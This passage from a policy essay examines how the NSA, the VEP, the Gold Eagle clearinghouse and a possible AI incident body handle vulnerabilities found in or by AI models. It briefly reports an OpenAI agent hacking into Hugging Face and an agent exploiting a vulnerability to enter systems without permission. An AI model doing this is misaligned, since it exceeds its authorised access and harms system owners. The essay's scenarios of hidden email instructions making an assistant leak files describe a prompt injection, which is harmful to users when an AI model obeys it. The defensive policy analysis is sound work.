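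Suppose the tests consist of 100 tasks, such as breaking into a copy of a hospital's network, and the threshold is 60. A model that completes 65 is covered. Its developer would want to know which 65 so that it could add filters against those attacks. Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they could send the developer the full results, only the score, or only the fact that the model is covered.

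The order sets no deadline for sharing and doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. The VEP charter doesn't cover dangerous capabilities, so "as appropriate" seems to be the only public rule on what the developer is told.

The NSA is well qualified to judge hacking ability, since its own staff do the same work, and there are sensible reasons to keep the tasks secret. Developers who knew the tasks could train a model to pass or fail them, and a task copied from a real foreign network would reveal an American target. These are much weaker reasons to hide a company's results from the company.

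The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's Director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. If the tests underrate a model, the government won't ask to examine it before criminals can use it, and if they overrate one, its developer may delay a useful product for a month.

Developers can voluntarily give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The public may get the model much later. Developers and officials choose the partners together, mainly to protect critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids. The order mentions rural hospitals as possible users of covered models, but no public document contains criteria for choosing partners. It is also unclear whether allied governments can qualify, according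 to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

The order leaves it to a separate framework to limit what officials may do with a model. The order's text does not stop the NSA from using its early copy to look for zero-days in other companies' products. The Congressional Research Service describes the 30 days as time to probe a model for both offensive and defensive uses. This is a natural interpretation, but the order itself refers only to assessing "advanced cyber capabilities".

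Suppose an NSA analyst uses the model on the first day to find the flaw in the office router. The VEP charter applies just as it would if the analyst had found the flaw unaided. If the secretariat acknowledges the submission that day and every agency agrees to disclose, the router's maker learns of the flaw within about 17 days. It then has 13 days to work on a patch before the trusted partners get the model. If the case has to wait a month for the board's next meeting, the process takes about seven weeks, and the maker learns of the flaw almost three weeks after the partners start using a model that can find it.

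The NSA also has unusually little reason to keep such a flaw secret, because its NOBUS argument would stop applying once the model goes on sale, and the agency knows roughly when that will be. Early access could therefore be very good for defence if the NSA reported its discoveries at once, but the public rules don't require it to report them any faster than usual.

### The unpublished framework

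Officials had until 1 August to write the framework. A White House official said on 3 August that it "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official added that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) reported that officials went over the framework on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and no public version seems to have appeared since.

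What else is known about the terms comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from the day of the meeting, gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models.
- Models have to stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who uses them.
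- Employees have limited access to a model during the 30 days, though it is unclear whether this means officials, the developer's staff or both.
- Officials from across the administration take part in the review, rather than a single office.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

Two of these terms would make it harder for one agency to hide what it learned. The NSA couldn't keep a test result to itself if officials from the Treasury and CISA also saw it, and the logs could later show who used a model and when. But the logs would not show what those people asked the model to do, and it is not publicly known who can inspect them. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

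Asking for nearly finished models means the results apply to the version customers will use, but it also leaves the developer little time to fix anything serious before the planned launch.

The exclusion of open models is the hardest term to justify. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so a warning before release matters most for the models the framework leaves out. The exclusion also fits poorly with the order, which defines a covered model by its hacking ability rather than by who can download it.

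A later Axios *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reports that the framework contains no process for companies to report incidents publicly. This gap had become more noticeable because an OpenAI agent had hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. European Union law, by comparison, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The Axios article also says that companies commented on a draft, but that officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text.

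Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes an industry worry that companies outside the meeting won't volunteer because they know too little about the terms. That seems likely, since a small company would be unwise to hand over its most valuable product for a month under rules it has never read. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

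### Gold Eagle

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched as Gold Eagle on 14 July. Software makers, including volunteers who maintain free software, had been receiving more flaw reports from AI tools than they could handle. Gold Eagle is supposed to stop people from scanning the same programs twice, check which flaws are real and get patches to the organisations that need them.

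The order required the Treasury Secretary to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, CISA and the NSA's Director. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Defense Department and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House's launch statement (2026) names the same departments but not the NSA. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so it may well be involved, but its role since the launch isn't public.

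Reports pass through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research organisation. Suppose a student uses an AI model to find the router flaw. The student fills in the *Vulnerability Reporting Form* of the CERT Coordination Center, the part of the institute that handles coordinated disclosure. The form gives the router's name and version and explains how the attack works, and the student can use a pseudonym. An institute spokesman told Cybersecurity Dive that automated tools then analyse the report and rank it by priority, and that important reports go to the CERT Coordination Center, whose staff can contact the router's maker.

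Officials have described the link between Gold Eagle and VINCE, the Carnegie Mellon platform, differently. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, called the platform the "intake portion" of the clearinghouse. CISA described Gold Eagle as an additional source of reports for VINCE, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. The route for reports may also have changed since the launch. The CERT Coordination Center announced that CISA would open its own platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September, and that all reports to CISA would have to go through it after 17 November. The announcement doesn't cover the effect on Gold Eagle.

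Experts supported the idea of a clearinghouse more than the way it was carried out. Katie Moussouris, a former government adviser, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. The government also knows which industries hostile states are targeting, so it can advise hospitals and software makers on which flaws to fix first. Dan Lorenc, head of the security company Chainguard, said the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

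Alex Stamos, a security officer at the company Corridor, thought the private sector was already doing the job well. The Linux Foundation and Chainguard, among others, had launched similar programmes. Stamos added that Congress had given the government's part of this work to CISA, which the administration had cut back and should rebuild. Moussouris thought the Treasury had neither the mission nor the relationships for the job. Lorenc expected most people to keep reporting flaws to the maker first, which would leave Gold Eagle with only a small share.

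Moussouris also said that the CERT Coordination Center has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months, and that a central store of unpatched flaws is a "juicy target" for hackers. The first problem worsens the second, because the store grows as reports wait longer. If 50 genuine flaws arrive each day and each stays unpatched for 10 days, the database holds about 500 unpatched flaws. If the wait grows to 60 days, it holds about 3,000. Someone who broke in could publish them, as the Shadow Brokers did with the NSA's tools, though attackers would still need to write exploits for many of the flaws.

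Companies may also hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix yet. Shane Barney, a former government security official, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail about how the law would protect those that came forward.

### Whether intelligence agencies can use Gold Eagle's findings

No official seems to have said publicly whether Gold Eagle's findings can enter the VEP, or whether the NSA may use them to break into foreign systems. The White House presents the programme as defensive. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), lists related questions that the launch left open, including how long findings will stay inside the programme and whether Gold Eagle will pass on every flaw in the same way.

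The VEP charter exempts flaws meant for rapid disclosure. The student's report should qualify, because the student sent it so that the maker could fix the router. A flaw that the clearinghouse finds in its own scans should also qualify if the staff intend to report it quickly. The exemption is sensible, since a review would only delay the warning.

However, nothing in the charter's public text stops an NSA official from reading the student's report and exploiting the flaw until the router's owners install a patch. The NSA wouldn't have to consult the board once the maker knew about the flaw. If the maker needs 60 days to write the patch and the hostile government's weapons-buying agency takes another 200 to install it, the NSA could read that agency's email for more than eight months without asking anybody to delay disclosure.

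Chinese intelligence officers have a similar opportunity under the 48-hour rule. Gold Eagle is less worrying because reporting is voluntary and the student can tell the maker directly. Using a flaw while its maker works on a patch also harms hospitals much less than preventing the patch.

The more serious danger is that the NSA could ask Gold Eagle to hold back a report. The exemption depends on what officials intend to do with a flaw, and they can change their minds. If the NSA learned on Wednesday that the weapons-buying agency used the router, it could argue that Monday's report should now go to the Equities Review Board. No public rule determines who would decide, or whether the student would find out.

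There is some evidence that the NSA takes the defensive side of this work seriously. In the week Gold Eagle launched, the NSA (2026) joined CISA and agencies from Japan and the Netherlands in publishing guidance on how to work with researchers who report flaws. The guidance is useful to companies but doesn't bind the NSA's own hackers.

### Memorandum 11 and government use of frontier models

On 5 June, three days after the executive order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The Congressional Research Service quotes its instruction to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", a group that includes the NSA's hackers as well as its defenders. The memorandum also gives the NSA's AI Security Center a role in helping companies protect their models and data centres, which could involve joint testing and sharing information. *Trump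 memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the aim is to guard them from foreign adversaries.

At Gold Eagle's launch, a senior White House official told reporters that the hunt for flaws would include using closed models such as Mythos, according to The Record. The statement was about the clearinghouse and does not establish how the NSA itself uses Mythos.

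Under the order and the memorandum, the NSA can assess a model, help its developer protect it, and use the model itself. These roles can conflict, because a developer that learns of a dangerous ability may block it for all users, including the NSA's hackers. The agency could avoid some of this conflict by arranging to use an unfiltered version, but if it did not disclose what it found, foreign governments that buy the public version would still learn less about their own weaknesses.

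### The order to suspend Anthropic's models

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version for general use, according to the Center for American Progress. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Users lost access to Fable that evening. The ban probably affected Americans too because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users within a few hours.

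The reasons are less certain because they come from press reports. Axios reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about Anthropic's models with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the day before. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger was apparently a jailbreak that Amazon had reported.

An unnamed source told Axios that the government had helped test Fable and explicitly approved its release. According to this source, officials then told Anthropic of a security threat but gave no details. The company asked what the threat was so it could fix it, but the government held to its demand. The administration relaxed the order some weeks later.

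On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was also limiting its next launch, giving GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Officials cleared a wider release in early July, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

The think tank concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The order rules out using its provisions to create a compulsory licence, but this gives companies little protection, because the government used a separate power, export controls, against Anthropic. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, but it had just seen the government use those controls against a competitor.

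This pressure weakens one of the incentives for government testers to be open. When CAISI tested models in 2025, a company that caught it hiding a weakness could have ended CAISI's access. A company that fears suddenly losing its main product would find it much harder to end the NSA's access.

### How close this is to an AI incident body under a security host

The United States has divided the work of an AI incident body among several agencies, and nobody seems to do some of it:

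| Task | Current arrangement | The NSA's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Assess how well models can hack | Secret tests under the executive order | Its Director makes the determination |
| Handle software flaws that AI finds | Gold Eagle, in the Treasury | The Treasury had to consult its Director |
| Handle jailbreaks and hidden behaviour in models | No reporting channel in the order, though CAISI has tested some companies' models | None under the order |
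| Receive public reports of AI incidents | No process in the framework, according to Axios | None |

For assessing hacking ability, the arrangement is already close to having a security agency host the body, because the official who decides which models are dangerous also runs an agency that could use them. For everything else, the arrangement is much further from that. Gold Eagle has a civilian host and mostly handles flaws in ordinary software. The NSA also learns about models mainly by testing them, and a developer can run its own tests on the same model, whereas it could not examine a report that a hospital had sent only to the NSA.

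The NSA is not known to have withheld from a developer anything it learned about the developer's model. The closest evidence is the account of Anthropic's suspension, which relies on one unnamed source who seems to speak for the company. The warning reportedly came from Amazon and reached the government through the Treasury, and the NSA's part, if it had one, is unknown. An agency that wanted to exploit a weakness secretly would also be unlikely to shut down the model, because that would end its own access. Haste or distrust is a more likely explanation, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February.

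If the source is right, though, officials withheld the details from the company best placed to fix the problem. OpenAI completely fixed the problem with ChatGPT Agent in one business day. Anthropic might not have been as fast, but it could have started on Friday afternoon. A host can therefore do harm by withholding information even if it does not intend to spy. Officials who can order a company to switch off a model also have less need to explain its flaws.

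The evidence that the government withholds information from the public is much stronger. The president ordered that the threshold for a covered model be classified, and a White House official defended keeping the framework private even though it appears to be unclassified.

The lack of a known case of the NSA hiding a finding about a model is only weak reassurance, because the tests are secret and the framework has existed for about four months. The public learned of EternalBlue, an NSA exploit, only because somebody stole it. If the agency had hidden a finding about a model in August 2026, outsiders would probably not know by December.

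## Which safeguards would keep a security host from withholding

One argument for letting a national security agency host an AI incident body is that the agency knows about attackers, but a civilian host could draw on that knowledge too. Suppose two hospitals report that their AI assistant has sent patients' files to an unfamiliar internet address. A civilian body might take this for a malfunction. The NSA might recognise the address from intercepted messages as one used by a hostile state's hackers, and the developer would then know to look for an attack. The NSA could do this even if a civilian body received the reports and sent it only the address, without explaining how the attack works.

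The NSA also employs people who break into systems for a living, and they could quickly judge whether a reported weakness is serious. This advantage is limited, because civilian testers at CAISI and AISI found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products in 2025.

A body that holds hundreds of unfixed weaknesses would attract thieves. Intelligence agencies have guarded buildings and vetted staff to keep them out, but their record is mixed, because the Snowden documents and EternalBlue both got out of the NSA. How much the body stores may matter more than who guards it. If it deletes the instructions for each attack once the developer has fixed the weakness, a thief will find only instructions for weaknesses that are still unfixed.

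Some incidents also need a fast response from an agency with legal powers. Under *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), an AI company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency could coordinate an emergency response. The agency could also demand information for an investigation. A legislature could give these powers to a civilian agency as easily as to a security agency.

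### What a security host would lose

Companies already hesitate to tell the government about their problems. They have tied sharing to protection from liability, according to *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation, also found it difficult to give companies effective incentives to disclose incidents. An intelligence agency as host would give companies another reason to keep quiet, especially those with foreign customers the agency might target.

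Suppose companies and hospitals discover 100 serious weaknesses a year. They would report 80 to a civilian host, which would get 60 percent of them fixed, or 48. If the host were a security agency instead, they would report only 40, and its better staff would get 90 percent of them fixed, or 36. The security host would need at least 54 reports to do better than the civilian one.

These numbers are invented, and the loss of trust might be smaller. Anthropic and OpenAI promptly told the government about the encryption weaknesses they found in 2026, although they knew the government includes the NSA. A law requiring companies to report would also help, but it couldn't easily reach a student or a foreign hospital. A company that distrusted the host could also report as little as the law allowed.

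The other drawback is the agency's offensive mission. The NSA's usual defence of secrecy, "nobody but us", is also unusually weak when a vulnerability arrives in a report, because somebody outside the government has already found it and others may be able to find it in the same way.

### What reformers have proposed for the VEP

In *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016), Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, who had both worked on cybersecurity at the National Security Council, thought the VEP was working well. But they worried that it could lapse again, as it had after 2010, because it was only an agreement among agencies, with few consequences for those that ignored it. They made ten recommendations, and the government has since adopted several at least in part.

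| Recommendation | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Make the process binding through an executive order | The 2017 charter covers all agencies, but it is a White House policy |
| Publish the criteria | Done in 2017 |
| Define the steps and who decides | Mostly done, but the charter leaves out voting rules and a time limit for appeals |
| Review retained flaws periodically | The charter requires a review every year |
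| Ban non-disclosure agreements with sellers | Not done; the charter exempts flaws bought under them |
| Move the secretariat from the NSA to Homeland Security | Not done |
| Publish yearly counts of flaws found, disclosed and retained, and the average delay | Only one year's count of disclosures seems to be public |
| Expand oversight by Congress | Since 2019, the law has required classified yearly reports |
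| Have independent bodies audit the process | No such audit seems to be public |
| Pay for more research into flaws | It is unclear how far spending has followed this plan |

The process lacks the reforms that would have restricted the intelligence agencies most. For example, Schwartz and Knake wanted the government to buy a flaw only if the seller gave up the right to resell it and let the government disclose it. Under that rule, the FBI could not have cited its contract as a reason to withhold its iPhone method from the board.

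Their last recommendation would shorten the time an agency can use each flaw. When the board decided to retain a flaw, researchers would immediately start looking for a replacement, and the agency would disclose the original once they found one. Finding a replacement was expensive in 2016, but a model that could do it over a weekend would make it much cheaper. The plan still depends on the agency disclosing the old flaw once it has the new one, instead of keeping both.

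CyberScoop reported that the paper "proved controversial" with several cybersecurity experts. Hennessey (2016), in *Vulnerabilities Equities Reform That Makes Everyone (And No One) Happy*, thought some of the paper's steps were useful but a few were counterproductive.

In May 2017, days after WannaCry, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Blake Farenthold introduced the *Protecting Our Ability to Counter Hacking Act of 2017*, or PATCH Act. It would have put the VEP into law and made the Secretary of Homeland Security chair of its board. The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB2481* (2017).

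The PATCH Act would have closed several gaps in today's charter. Every agency would have had to submit any vulnerability that was not publicly known, and the bill contains no exemption for sellers' contracts, foreign partners or sensitive operations. A flaw would not have counted as publicly known just because the product's maker knew about it. The bill also defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger to cause "unexpected or unintended behavior". That definition would cover most jailbreaks and hidden behaviour in AI models, which the charter may not cover.

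The board might have been less inclined to disclose flaws. Its six permanent members would have been Homeland Security, Commerce, the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, and the last four had an obvious interest in using flaws. The Treasury, State and Energy would have joined only for cases in their own areas. The bill required "periodic review" of retained flaws but set no interval, so the board could have chosen to review them every five years.

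In FCW's *What the PATCH Act doesn't do* (2017), Schwartz supported the bill's oversight rules but preferred an executive order, because he thought each president should be able to shape the process. Michael Daniel, who had run the process under Obama, pointed out that the bill provided no staff for the board and no clear way to settle disagreements. He and Schwartz also said that some agencies saw the National Security Council as a more neutral leader than Homeland Security.

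Schwartz's preference for flexibility is reasonable for a process that handles the government's own secrets. Flexibility suits an AI incident body less well, because a company that reports a weakness needs to know that the next president can't change the rules on how that weakness may be used.

Like Jason Healey and Daniel, the security company Rapid7 wants the government to update the VEP for the age of AI. It also wants AI developers to disclose their models' capabilities in a standard form, which would leave a security agency with fewer capabilities to keep secret.

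### What each safeguard would prevent

A civilian host prevents the people who want to exploit a weakness from reading about it first and deciding who else is told. This protection can disappear if the host has to share the reports it receives. China's industry ministry is a civilian host of sorts, but its reports can reach the Ministry of State Security. Civilian officials can also withhold information for their own reasons. The Commerce Department imposed the controls that shut down Anthropic's Fable, and officials reportedly gave the company no details of the threat. A civilian host also needs skilled staff, but the administration has cut back CISA, the obvious candidate. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) urged Congress in December to strengthen the country's cybersecurity institutions.

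A legal duty to tell the developer would directly address the main problem. The 2026 executive order lets officials share their assessments "as appropriate", but a law could require them to do so within two business days. It should also require enough detail for the developer to reproduce the problem. Otherwise the host could write that the assistant "may mishandle files" and claim to have complied.

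A duty to tell the developer about reported weaknesses needs a few exceptions, for example when the developer's own staff may have planted the weakness. A judge could decide on these exceptions, as happens when Dutch police want to delay telling a developer about a weakness. The weakness's value for intelligence should not be an acceptable reason. The duty would still leave the public uninformed, and it would not cover weaknesses the agency found itself unless the law included them.

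A time limit on retention would help when officials are slow or can't agree. Under the charter, a flaw stays secret during an appeal, however long the appeal takes. If retention expired after 30 days, the agency would have to win a new decision to keep the flaw secret, and a deadlock would lead to disclosure. The limit would also help with the many AI-discovered flaws that Healey and Daniel expect, because an overloaded board would disclose those it had no time to discuss. The board might then disclose a valuable flaw by accident, but the loss would be smaller if an outsider had already reported the flaw.

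The deadline would not prevent harm in the first 30 days, and officials could renew every case automatically. They could also delay the start of the count if, as in the VEP, it began only when the secretariat acknowledged a submission. An AI incident body should therefore count from when the reporter sends the report.

A ban on offensive use of submitted reports would remove much of the reason to withhold them. It would also fit existing practice, because outsiders report flaws to US agencies through channels separate from the VEP, as Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* explains. The ban would be difficult to enforce, because an analyst could read a report and later claim to have found the same flaw independently, and it would be hard to prove that the report had helped. The body could reduce this risk by keeping reports away from the agency's hackers and making the agency keep a dated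 record of the flaws it already knows about.

The ban would not help if the agency was already using the weakness. Suppose the NSA has been using a weakness to read a ministry's files for a year when a hospital reports the same weakness. The NSA doesn't need the report, but it still wants to prevent the fix. A security host would therefore need both the ban and the duty to tell the developer.

Moving the VEP's secretariat out of the intelligence services would prevent them from losing a report or delaying its paperwork. Schwartz and Knake acknowledged that the NSA's defensive directorate, which ran the secretariat, had argued strongly for cybersecurity. They wanted to move the secretariat because the NSA was merging that directorate with its intelligence side. Mozilla said that the Department of Homeland Security had already earned trust through its disclosure programmes.

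An independent secretariat would matter more in an AI incident body than in the VEP, because the incident body's reports come from outside. If the secretariat opened every report first, the intelligence side could not hide that one had arrived, though it could still withhold its own discoveries.

Independent auditors could catch officials who break the other rules. Suppose the host improperly delays 5 of the 200 reports it receives in a year. An auditor who checks 20 reports at random has about a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of the five, and an auditor who checks 60 has about an 84 percent chance. But an auditor can't sample a report that the host has deleted. Each reporter should therefore get a numbered receipt, so the auditor can look for gaps in the sequence.

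Schwartz and Knake wanted the agencies' inspectors general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a separate federal watchdog, to audit the VEP. Using both seems wise because an inspector general works inside the agency under review. But even a good audit usually comes after the harm, and the auditor may have no power to reverse a decision, as is the case in Britain.

Published counts would let outsiders see whether the host was withholding more reports each year, and the counts need not reveal any particular flaw. GCHQ announced in April 2016 that it had disclosed 20 flaws in the first three months of that year, and the PATCH Act would have required yearly figures for flaws reviewed, released and withheld.

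However, an average can obscure a long delay. If a host reports 99 weaknesses to developers after one day each and one after 400 days, its average delay is only about five days, but the one it held back could be the most dangerous. The host should therefore also publish its longest delay and the number of reports that missed the deadline, though even these figures won't show how serious each weakness was.

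### Where the law sends AI incident reports

The main laws already in force require developers to report incidents to civilian bodies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The office may pass reports on to the federal government, so the NSA could still see them. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

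*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examines ten bills on advanced AI in seven American states. Four had become law by August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. These laws mainly target catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Their reporting duties might therefore not cover a weakness that makes an assistant leak a hospital's files, even though an intelligence agency might want to use it.

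AI companies seem to have no general duty under federal law to report incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks voluntary reporting is not enough and wants mandatory reporting, along with a power to investigate serious incidents.

Federal plans divide the work among several agencies. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a Senate bill that expired at the end of the congressional term, would have had NIST and CISA improve the tracking of AI vulnerabilities. It would also have created a public database of voluntary incident reports and given the NSA a centre for research and advice.

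According to *AI Incident Response* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives NIST, including CAISI, the task of bringing AI into the standards and methods of incident response teams. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, separates the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports to "a designated government body". The Action Plan's task concerns standards and does not make NIST the body that receives those reports.

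The NSA took a larger part in October 2026, when it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with NIST and CISA. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. If developers followed all three, an agency would have little left to withhold.

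The guidance covers incidents where an AI agent does something significant that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to do. NSA (2026) gives the example of an agent that discovers and exploits a vulnerability to enter a system without permission. An attack that uses hidden instructions to make an assistant leak files would not count. A company that discovers that somebody else's model is vulnerable to such an attack may therefore have no legal duty to report it, and will do so only if it trusts the recipient.

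### Ninety days of silence

Suppose a company that makes hospital software discovers that a hidden instruction in an email makes a popular hosted AI assistant send its user's files to a stranger. The company reports this to an AI incident body on a Monday. The host's intelligence arm, or the agency that a civilian host consults, knows that a foreign ministry uses the assistant. It wants the weakness kept secret for 90 days so that it can read the ministry's files, and it values that access at $20 million. The developer needs three days to fix the weakness. If criminals find it first, they will do $200 million of damage.

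The value of silence depends on how likely criminals are to find the weakness in those 93 days. At RAND's rate of 5.7 percent a year, the chance is about 1.5 percent and the expected harm is $3 million, so an honest official might agree to wait. But that rate predates today's AI models. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that confidentiality protects users much less now that attackers "can ask their own LLM", a language model like those defenders use. If the rate for this weakness is 50 percent a year, the chance over 93 days is 1 − 0.5^(93/365), or about 16 percent, and the expected harm is $32 million. The table uses this higher rate.

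| Arrangement | Developer learns | Fix is ready | Chance that criminals find it first | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security host without safeguards | Day 90 at the earliest | Day 93 | 16% | $32 million |
| Security host with safeguards | Day 7 at the latest | Day 10 | 1.9% | $3.8 million |
| Civilian host that tells the developer first | Day 1 | Day 4 | 0.8% | $1.5 million |

If a security host has no safeguards, the intelligence arm reads the report on Monday afternoon, while the host thanks the company and promises to investigate. By day 90 the ministry is negotiating, so the intelligence arm asks for another 90 days, and no rule prevents it. The hospitals' best protection is the company, which can lose patience and tell the developer. The host could remove that protection by making silence a condition of reporting, so the law should guarantee that reporters remain free to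 contact the developer.

With the safeguards, an independent secretariat records the report on Monday, sends the company a receipt and prepares to give the developer the details within two business days. The intelligence arm asks for an exception. The judge can refuse at once, because access to a ministry's files is not a permitted reason. If the judge is too busy to rule, the secretariat still tells the developer on day 7. An analyst could break the ban and use the weakness during that week, and an auditor might not discover this until months later. But the agency would have gained only a few days' access, and the hospitals would have a fix by day 10.

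A civilian host could do even better by telling the developer on Tuesday and consulting the NSA afterwards. The host sends the NSA the address that received the files, and the NSA replies that a hostile intelligence service uses that address. The developer can then search its records for other victims. If the NSA has a defensive reason for a short delay, such as watching the attackers to identify those victims, it can ask the developer to wait, since the developer understands the danger to its customers.

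The civilian host could also end up withholding the flaw if it consulted the NSA before telling the developer. The agency might say that 90 days of silence would prevent an attack, and cite intelligence too secret to show the host's staff. The staff would find it hard to refuse a request they couldn't check, and the hospitals could wait as long as they would under a security host without safeguards. A civilian host therefore also needs the duty to tell the developer, and the deadline.
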